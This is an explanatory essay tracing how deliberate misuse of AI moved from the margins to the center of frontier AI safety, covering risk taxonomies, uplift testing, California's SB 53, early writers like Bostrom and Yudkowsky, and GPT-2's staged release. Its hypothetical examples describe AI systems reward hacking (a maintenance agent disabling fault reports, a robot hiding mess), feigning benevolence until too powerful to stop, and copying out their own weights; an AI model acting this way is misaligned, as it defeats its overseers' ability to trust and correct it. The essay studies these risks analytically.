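# How catastrophic misuse became a central concern of frontier AI safety

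## What do misuse and misalignment mean?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. In the 2000s and early 2010s, people who wrote about extreme risks from AI worried mostly about misalignment and wrote little about misuse. By the mid-2020s, the leading AI companies and governments were testing new models first of all for whether they could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

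They ran these tests on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Nobody has a precise test for that, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA). A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

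### One outage, four causes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It groups risks by who or what drives the harm, rather than by subject, such as cyber attack or biology, because a hostile user and a badly trained machine call for different defenses. Suppose a regional hospital network goes down for two days and doctors lose access to patient records.

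Perhaps a criminal had a model find a weakness in the hospital's software and write a program to lock its files, then demanded a ransom. This would be misuse, because the user intended the harm and the developer did not. The remedy is to keep such people from using the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, run software that flags suspicious conversations, and reserve the strongest cyber abilities for users it has vetted. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could often remove the refusals with some further training. Defenders can also use AI to patch hospital software before anyone attacks it.

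Now suppose that nobody wanted the network down. The hospital had put an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, in charge of computer maintenance. In training, the agent had earned a reward for every fault report it closed, and the quickest way to close reports was to shut off the software that generated them, which caused the outage. Refusals and user vetting don't help with this kind of misalignment, because no user asked for anything harmful. The developer needs better oversight during training, so that the reward goes to the behavior people want, and a second line of defense in case that fails. For the second line, Shah and colleagues treat the model like an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and a monitor over its actions. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post for general readers, gives a more everyday example, in which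 someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken.

In the DeepMind definition, a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. It doesn't require anything like conscious thought, only that the reason for the bad output lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it. The maintenance agent qualifies because the faulty reward was part of its training. On this reading, so does a loan-screening model that marks down applicants from minority groups.

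The reason can also lie outside the system. Suppose the agent restarted an old server, as the manual recommended, and the server never came back. The technicians knew it wouldn't, but they had never written this down, and the agent had only the written records. This is a mistake, and the usual remedies from safety engineering apply: testing the agent, giving it better information, introducing it where little is at stake, and checking each action before it takes effect. Shah and colleagues doubt that a mistake alone will often cause severe harm, because defenses that can stop an attacker should usually stop a mistake too. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that inadvertently produces a dangerous technology.

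Or perhaps nobody in particular was to blame. Several companies were racing to sell maintenance agents to hospitals. Each knew that six more months of testing would be wise, but also that a rival would take the contracts in the meantime. They all sold early, and the agents from different vendors interfered with one another until the network failed. This is a structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives or competition, with no single person or system at fault. If one company had waited, it would have lost sales and changed little else. The fitting remedy is a rule that binds every company at once, such as a shared testing standard or liability for the damage. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because the solutions often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

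Real cases will be harder to classify, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. They mention a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company. Some critics doubt that anyone can still separate misuse from misalignment. The researchers' definition of misuse also covers only harm against the developer's wishes, so it oddly excludes a government that trains a model to attack hospitals. The plainer definition, harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, includes this case.

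Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want can also help people who want to do terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AGI would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

Other sources divide the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The agent that gamed its reward and the agent that restarted the wrong server could therefore both count as malfunctions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists many more schemes,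 including one that groups accidents with misuse. In the 2010s, "accident" was the usual word for unintended harm from a badly designed system, including what people now call misalignment. Dragan and colleagues still write "accidents" where the longer DeepMind paper uses "mistakes".

### When misuse is catastrophic

Most misuse of AI is nowhere near catastrophic. When Shah and colleagues wrote, most publicly known cases involved manipulating information, such as deepfakes that flattered a political candidate or scam calls that imitated someone's voice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists many incidents and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, but even a large number of frauds does not amount to a catastrophe.

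Catastrophic misuse is misuse that could cause mass casualties, or damage on the scale of a national disaster or worse. Thresholds vary widely. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. Its figure for deaths is 20,000 times SB 53's figure for casualties, which also includes serious injuries. An attack that closed every hospital in a large city could easily meet SB 53's threshold but fall far short of the survey's.

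Police, laws and social norms already stop most people who would like to do mass harm. Shah and colleagues describe four ways AI could weaken this protection and push misuse toward that end of the scale. A single person could gain the expertise and workforce that only an organization has today. AI could help attackers avoid detection, though it could also help the police. The technology could change faster than institutions adapt. Automation could remove the need for accomplices. For example, one person can now use a car as a weapon and might later use a fleet of them.

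They worry more about biological weapons than about the other CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, because disease spreads by contagion, attackers seem to have a strong advantage over defenders, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They add that how much AI contributes remains very uncertain.

### Why testers measure uplift

A dangerous-sounding answer from a model proves little by itself. If the model recites a page from a microbiology textbook, the would-be attacker has gained a page that he could have found in a library. What matters is uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools already available, such as a search engine. In the simplest case,

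uplift = P(success with the model and existing tools) − P(success with existing tools alone).

If 20 of 100 novices in a hypothetical trial complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 23 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the model's uplift is three percentage points. A tester without the internet-only comparison would report 23 and credit the model with what the internet did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports an experiment with this design, in which subjects attempted a complex procedure with either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet only. Uplift can mean wider access to known biological threats or help with making new or worse ones, a distinction that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from a 2024 OpenAI trial. Search engines are a stronger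 baseline for known threats, since much about them is already published.

Companies and lawmakers have both written the comparison into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's capability threshold for CBRN weapons, "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for someone without expert knowledge, and criticizes the developer for not specifying how much uplift is material. California legislators excluded from SB 53 any risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. They added this exemption late, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

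How much risk a model adds depends on what counts as an existing tool. Under SB 53, the other source has to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a different baseline, comparing the developer's model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3. In its trial, novices used one of the two models to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and the difference was not statistically significant. The developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence among others.

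Even if those scores are right, they measure only how much Beam would help someone who already has Kimi K3, not how much either model would help someone who has only a search engine. A fair argument for this baseline is that withholding Beam protects nobody if an equally helpful model is readily available. But if every developer compares its model with the most recent release, each new model can pass while the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

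### How to tell whether a concern is central

People can check whether misuse moved from the margin of AI safety to its center using at least five kinds of evidence: the topics of research agendas, the capabilities companies test for, the risks named in laws, spending, and expert rankings. This evidence doesn't always support the same conclusion.

Research agendas and surveys of the science already differ in which risks they emphasize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, has four sections on malicious use and one on loss of control. The risk assessment chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July, has a section on loss of control but no section title that mentions misuse.

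Company testing tends to focus on weapons and hacking. Dragan and colleagues write that DeepMind regularly evaluates its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and they single out cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. But a model that can break into a network could do so at a person's direction or on its own, so a high score on a hacking test raises concern about both criminals and misaligned agents.

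SB 53 is hard to classify as a law about either misuse or misalignment. The AGORA text lists three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Only the weapons clause is plainly about misuse. The cyber clause might not cover the criminal in the hospital example if he directed the model closely at every step.

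Spending would be a good measure if anyone could separate the money spent on misuse from the money spent on misalignment. But a company that builds monitoring software to catch hostile users can use much the same software on its own AI agents, and its accounts will not divide the salaries between the two purposes.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and participants could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings of 24 risks. When asked for their three greatest concerns over the next five years, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. On average severity, however, weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49 out of 5 with competition between developers and with "dangerous capabilities", a category that mixes misuse, misalignment and plain failure. Without new precautions, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks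 a 21% chance of catastrophe within five years and misalignment about 17%. The 95% interval around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The rankings by concern and severity also differed for overreliance on AI, which was eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. This may be partly because every expert answered the question about concern, while only those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity.

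### Six dates

- 2018: Miles Brundage and colleagues define the "malicious use" of AI, a forerunner of today's "misuse".
- 2019: Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe divide AI risk into accidents, misuse and structure.
- 2024: OpenAI publishes a trial of whether a language model helps people to plan a biological threat.
- April 2, 2025: Google DeepMind publishes its four risk areas.
- September 29, 2025: Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, as the Office of Governor Newsom announces in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).
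- June 2026: Saeri and colleagues publish their survey, with weapons and cyberattacks as the most common top concern.

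## Why did early writers on AI risk put human misuse second?

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (tiny machines, some of which might copy themselves) threatened to make humans an endangered species. Much of his fear was about how people might use these technologies. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, which has kept them in the hands of states. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction, and anything that copies itself would keep spreading after its release. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue the most dangerous research.

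Warnings about misuse were in print and widely read when a few writers began to work out what could go wrong with very capable AI. They knew Joy's essay and took misuse seriously, but saw it mostly as a danger of other technologies.

### Terrorists with nanobots, programmers with good intentions

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He called the sudden disasters "bangs" and ranked eleven of them roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim.

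Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, and nuclear war came second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone turns it off was third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, and a genetically engineered biological agent was fifth.

Bostrom's case for the top entry resembles Joy's. A destructive, self-copying machine looked much easier to build than a defense against it, and its maker would need no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. He imagined "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" creating the engineered virus, but added that researchers could also create one by accident, as an Australian team had recently done with a mouse virus. In the entry on superintelligence, though, someone who means well asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

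Bostrom directly compared malice with accident only for nanotechnology, where accidents worried him less and ranked sixth. Careful engineers could guard against accidents by leaving out self-copying, making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, or keeping them in sealed containers. Someone who wanted a catastrophe would skip these precautions. Nobody in 2002 had a comparable list for a superintelligence, which may be why well-meaning programmers could cause the catastrophe in his AI entry, as terrorists could in his first entry. This is an inference, since Bostrom gives no reason for leaving malicious users out of the AI entry.

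### The Singularity Institute and the AI that takes no orders

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked only on AI. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to design a "Friendly AI" that would remain benevolent even as it rewrote itself and became far more intelligent than people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) noted that AI was fourth on Bostrom's list. He nevertheless wanted people to work on AI before nanotechnology, and he treated the danger that people would misuse other inventions as a reason to build AI. He argued that a Friendly AI could help build defenses against hostile nanomachines and would refuse to build nanotechnological weapons, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

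Yudkowsky wanted this AI to refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger. He contrasted it with a toaster oven, which does not understand its purpose and will burn a slice of bread as readily as toast it. A tool that nobody could misuse would have to understand its own purpose, and he wrote that it would then have "stopped being a tool." This picture leaves little room for misuse, because the AI would refuse to help criminals if its builders succeeded and would kill everyone, criminals included, if they failed badly enough.

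Hostile groups do appear in the text, mainly in the reply to Joy. Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not relinquish AI because there is no "we" that could make and keep such a decision. Computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. Joy feared such individuals too, but Yudkowsky worried about rogue states and fringe groups more for their carelessness about Friendliness than for their aims. In another passage he imagined a future with many superintelligences, each running its own community, and compared it to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Sooner or later one of them would be an "evil aggressor AI", acting without orders from any person. His preferred answer was a single benevolent AI that would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system and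 block any attack.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained why he concentrated on mistakes. He wrote that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so the worrying case is someone who presses a button with complete confidence and is wrong about what it does. He loosely divided such failures into two kinds, both of which happen to people trying to make a benevolent machine. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own code. In a philosophical failure, the code may work, but the builders have chosen the wrong goal and would help nobody even if they achieved it.

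*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short paper from the institute, best sums up its position in the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". "Malice" here means the malice of machines, and Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. They worried that a superintelligent AI might have other uses for the energy and materials humans need to survive, and that it might imitate benevolence until it was too powerful to stop. No section deals with people who want to do harm. The nearest thing is a clause about an AI arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win, which is a structural risk rather than misuse.

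### Bostrom's two principal-agent problems

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger readership. In his chapter on control, he distinguished two principal-agent problems. Economists use this term for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on its behalf.

The first problem is between humans. Whoever sponsors an AI project has to worry that its scientists and programmers will serve their own ends, for example by sabotaging the system or secretly taking it over. Bostrom regarded this as a familiar problem that could be addressed with background checks, software that records every change to the code, independent auditors, and similar measures. He conceded that these take time and money, that a project in a close race might skimp on them, and that the result could be catastrophic. The second problem is between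 the project and the superintelligence it builds. Bostrom called this the control problem, thought it would need new techniques, and devoted much of the rest of the book to it.

The first problem in this pair covers only the part of misuse in which the staff act against the sponsor, so the pair doesn't match the division between misuse and misalignment. A dictator who wants to rule the world could have loyal programmers and an obedient machine, which would solve both problems and leave everyone else in serious danger. Bostrom did allow that the sponsor could be anything from one individual to humanity as a whole, and if it is humanity, the dictator counts as a disloyal agent. Still, the remedies he listed are those of an employer, such as background checks on staff, and they wouldn't stop a dictator who runs the project. He addressed that danger mainly in a later chapter, where he proposed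 a norm that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all.

### Explanations for the ordering

The reason that Yudkowsky stated, that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, depends heavily on how many people are able to. Suppose that N people could each cause a global catastrophe, and that each of them, independently, has a probability p of choosing to do so in a given year. Then

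P(at least one does) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million, the yearly chance is about 0.01% with 100 such people and about 63% with a million. Yudkowsky's reason therefore works well if only a few advanced projects could build a dangerous AI, but Joy had in mind technologies that millions of people could use. By 2001 Yudkowsky himself expected that, with enough computing power, "any good hacker may be able to" create an AI, and on that forecast his reason becomes weaker every year. But more builders would also make more mistakes, so the formula alone doesn't show that misuse should come first.

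Four other explanations are worth testing, though all are at least partly reconstructions. Two rest on premises that the early writers stated but didn't use to set misuse aside, and the other two rest on circumstances that they don't give as reasons in these texts.

**People can't misuse a system they can't steer.** If no one knows how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, then a terrorist who builds one to attack a city and a philanthropist who builds one to cure cancer both get a machine that pursues some other goal. Their intentions make no difference until someone solves the control problem. The premise that no one knows how to choose a superintelligence's goal appears throughout the institute's work and *Superintelligence*, and the conclusion follows fairly naturally from it.

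People don't always need to control an AI system to misuse it. A doomsday cult that wants everybody dead could simply build one and let it loose. Control is also a matter of degree, since a system might reliably write a computer virus on request even though it shouldn't be trusted to run an economy. At best, the argument that misuse requires control is a reason to solve control first. Misuse would still be a problem afterward, because terrorists could control the system too.

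**A sudden jump would leave little time for misuse.** Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the first AI able to do AI research as well as a human might improve itself to superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could prepare. If so, there would be hardly any time when AI was capable enough to help a terrorist but not yet too powerful for anyone to use. They discussed speed to show that safety work had to start early, not to make this point about misuse.

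This is probably the best of the four explanations, because the argument about steering also becomes much stronger if there is no period in between. Yet even the early texts discuss some weaker AI. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a near-human AI telling an unethical customer to buy a "tool-level AI" instead. He was joking about people who complain that technology has no conscience, but a misuse researcher would worry about a market in AI tools without one. Later writers took the stages more seriously. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger found that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI capability. On that view, how misuse and misalignment rank depends on which level a writer has in mind. Some have since argued that misuse becomes possible before AI takeover does.

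AI has now been useful and widely available for several years without reaching superintelligence. A sudden jump could still come, and the 2010 paper said only that the jump "may" be sudden.

**Biosecurity was a separate field.** It had its own specialists, institutions and laws. *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered biotechnology and AI in separate chapters, and Bostrom gave the engineered virus its own entry, which didn't involve AI. When risks are sorted by technology, a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus falls under biology, and writers on AI can leave the case to others.

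That explains why these risks were treated separately, but not why writers failed to connect them, since the same few people often wrote about all of them. Yudkowsky came close to connecting them in 2001. He pointed out that laboratories already sold custom DNA and would turn DNA into proteins for paying customers, so anyone clever enough to predict how proteins fold could order the parts for nanotechnology by mail. Today's concern about AI and biological weapons shares some elements of this scenario, but in his version the superintelligence places the order itself, and no human attacker asks it for help.

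The published record gives little support to the idea that early writers kept quiet about how AI could be used as a weapon because they worried about information hazards. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Nobody can rule this explanation out, because such silence leaves no trace. But Joy wanted to restrict dangerous knowledge and still described the dangers in a national magazine. Bostrom openly discussed doomsday viruses and the mouse experiment, and he doubted that anyone could contain the findings of open biotechnology research "no matter how grave the potential danger". It would be odd for these writers to discuss nanobots and viruses freely but censor themselves about AI, which in 2002 could do far less harm than either.

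### "AI safety" as accident prevention

By 2016 machine learning had advanced enough for researchers in industry to take up the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did much to define the field for them. The group described their topic as accidents that come from poor design, and all five of the problems they proposed are about accidents. They noted that public discussions often called accident risk "AI safety", and they used the term that way in their title.

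"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated the problems with a cleaning robot whose owner just wants a clean office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect), or cover a mess with a sheet because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out somebody's phone because its owner can't check every decision. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

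"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists misuse near its end, under the name "abuse", as one of six related problems. The entry contains only a question about how to prevent people from using machine learning systems to attack or harm others, and a reference to a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. A footnote distinguishes abuse, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" to break into a website, from security problems, such as a criminal fooling someone else's face recognition system. Amodei and colleagues still called research on all six problems urgent and promising.

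The older explanations don't fit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" well. The paper deliberately avoided arguments about superintelligence, which it said could become needlessly speculative, so the expectation of a sudden jump can't be why it set misuse aside. The reason seems to be more practical: it focused on problems that machine learning researchers could experiment on immediately. A researcher can change a reward function and see whether a cleaning robot still hides the mess, but when a criminal successfully trains a hacking system, the learning has worked as intended.

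They also expected relatively little harm from systems that only make recommendations to a human user, such as speech systems, and more from those that act directly on the world, such as controllers of industrial machinery. This was reasonable for the speech systems of 2016, but it is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can act on advice from a program that only produces text.

### The exceptions

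Some writers did put malicious people at the center. In 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy published *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*. They started from computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defenses so that defenders know what to expect. AI safety researchers had written hundreds of papers on how to make a machine safe but, as far as Pistono and Yampolskiy knew, none on how someone would deliberately make a dangerous one. The two listed people who might try, including armies, governments, corporations, criminals and doomsday cults, and described conditions that would help them, such as secret source code and the lack of an international oversight board. Their guidelines were general and gave a would-be attacker little technical help. But their catalog of motives directly counters the claim that people can't misuse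 an AI they can't steer, because several of the people on the list would be content with a machine that destroys everything.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also distinguished misuse risks from accident risks in a 2016 essay on the risks of advanced AI as an opportunity for philanthropy. He thought AI might greatly speed up the development of other powerful technologies, and that authoritarians or terrorists who got hold of the results could do almost unlimited damage, some of it permanent. Bostrom's list had separated the risks of AI from those of weapons made by people, but in Karnofsky's account AI helps people make the weapons. Karnofsky didn't rank misuse above accidents, and he cautioned against letting misuse dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies. But he thought it worth asking what people could do in advance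 to prevent it.

Bostrom also gave misuse more attention after *Superintelligence*. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he again named two problems, but this time he paired the control problem with a political problem, which is how to ensure that the people and institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good. The dictator with loyal programmers and an obedient machine has solved the control problem but still poses the political problem.

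The paper's subject was whether developers should share their code, research, data and plans. Sharing could help with the political problem by making it harder for one small group to monopolize advanced AI. It could also make the control problem worse by narrowing the gap between competitors, so that a developer who paused for safety would lose the race. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good for both problems, but he was much less sure about openness in source code and basic science.

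## How did language models bring misuse into AI safety?

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop at the University of Oxford. A year later, 26 people published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report based on the workshop and further research. It examined how society could forecast and prevent deliberate harm from AI. The 26 included Roman Yampolskiy, who had catalogued the people who might build a malevolent AI on purpose, and Dario Amodei, a lead author of the 2016 paper that treated AI safety as the prevention of accidents.

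*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described AI safety as an adjacent field, which tries to make systems do what their designers and users want without unintended harm. The report instead studied intentional harm. It also looked less far ahead than Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, and considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years.

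Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument was about the cost of attacks. Someone who wants to steal passwords can send the same crude email to a million people, or can study one person and write a message that seems to come from a friend. The second method, known as spear phishing, works better but takes skilled labor for every victim. If an AI system did the research and writing, an attacker could send convincing personal messages to many people. More people could then carry out such attacks, and less valuable victims would be worth targeting. Brundage and colleagues expected similar changes across digital, physical and political security, including automated hacking, drones that carry explosives, and targeted propaganda.

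The group did not treat biology as a separate domain. They thought the largest harms, such as an attack on a facility for weapons of mass destruction, were also the least likely, because the organizations with the most to lose would adopt new defenses first. Looking further ahead, however, they expected AI to become central to many security problems "well before" it could outperform humans at everything. They also feared that very capable systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, so that whoever obtained one could use it for any purpose.

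By the following year, the division of AI risk into misuse and accidents was common enough to draw criticism. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it "a prevailing approach in the field" and argued that it left out structural risk. In their view, both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They cited a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars.

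Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about AI policy for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security. Their remark is good evidence that misuse had become half of the standard picture among policy analysts, but little evidence of what technical safety researchers were working on.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Three days after that essay, on February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a system learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue almost any passage a user gives it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would publish only a much smaller version because of concerns about malicious use. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails.

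Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all worked on the 2018 report, helped write the announcement. The report had suggested that researchers assess the risks of their work before publishing it, and OpenAI was now trying this with GPT-2. The company said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit who would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

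In May, OpenAI turned the decision into what it called a staged release, in which it released larger and larger versions of the model and studied the effects of each before releasing the next. The size of a language model is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had released a version with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

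MIT Technology Review reported that researchers disagreed about whether this was prudence or a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. OpenAI had also let a few journalists use the full model while keeping it from independent researchers, and one of the resulting articles ran under a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse.

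EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that whoever finds a flaw in a product keeps it quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. But no manufacturer can fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

Hugh Zhang made a different case for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, because knowing how a bomb works doesn't protect anyone from it, but that deceptive ones lose much of their power once everybody knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that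 photographs could be altered. High school students can now use Photoshop, and it has done relatively little damage. Zhang classed GPT-2 as a deceptive technology, like Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Zhang's argument was a good one for GPT-2, but it depended on what language models could do. He wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible. If a later model could help someone build a weapon, his own distinction would be a reason to restrict it.

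In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. They sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people who could build a simple malicious tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage of GPT-2's announcement had prompted much of this discussion, which had already declined by mid-May.

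This is fairly good evidence that amateurs were not an immediate threat, but much weaker evidence about states and organized criminals, who rarely plan in public. The full model was also unavailable for most of the period, so the delay might partly explain the low level of misuse. But students at two universities had independently reproduced GPT-2 by the time OpenAI finished its release, and one group published its version, so any protection from the delay could only be temporary. It can also be brief, as when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later, and they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

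With GPT-2, OpenAI set a precedent for withholding a model because of what its users could do with it. But the harms OpenAI listed were far less severe than mass casualties.

### How safety researchers ranked misuse in 2020

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

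- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people permanently lose control to them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
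- One or more people intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war.

The median probability for each of these scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The researchers could also choose "other scenarios", which had a median of 20%.

The researchers' answers varied widely around those medians. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ran from 5% to 20%, and for some other options that range was twice as wide. The researchers were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

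Misuse was a recognized minority concern in 2020, still well behind misalignment. The first three scenarios in the survey are all about misaligned systems, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total, at least four times the median for misuse. Misuse seemed to have caught up with the scenario that had started the field because the survey split misalignment into three scenarios but didn't divide misuse into terrorism, dictatorship and crime.

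The question also covered only existential catastrophes. A biological attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but it wouldn't normally count as existential. A respondent could give misuse a low probability and still think it was the most likely way for AI to kill a million people. The survey didn't cover which danger would come first.

In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander was surprised that survey respondents hadn't ranked war and misuse above superintelligence. Even if the speculation about superintelligence was entirely correct, he wrote, people could do something terrible with AI before anyone built a superintelligent system. He also noted that respondents in government or policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse than technical researchers did, by roughly 15% to 10%.

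### From one dangerous specialty to many

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues published an experiment with a drug-discovery model. Such models propose new molecules and predict their properties, so that chemists can discard toxic candidates early. The researchers had the model look for toxic molecules instead. According to a later summary by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours.

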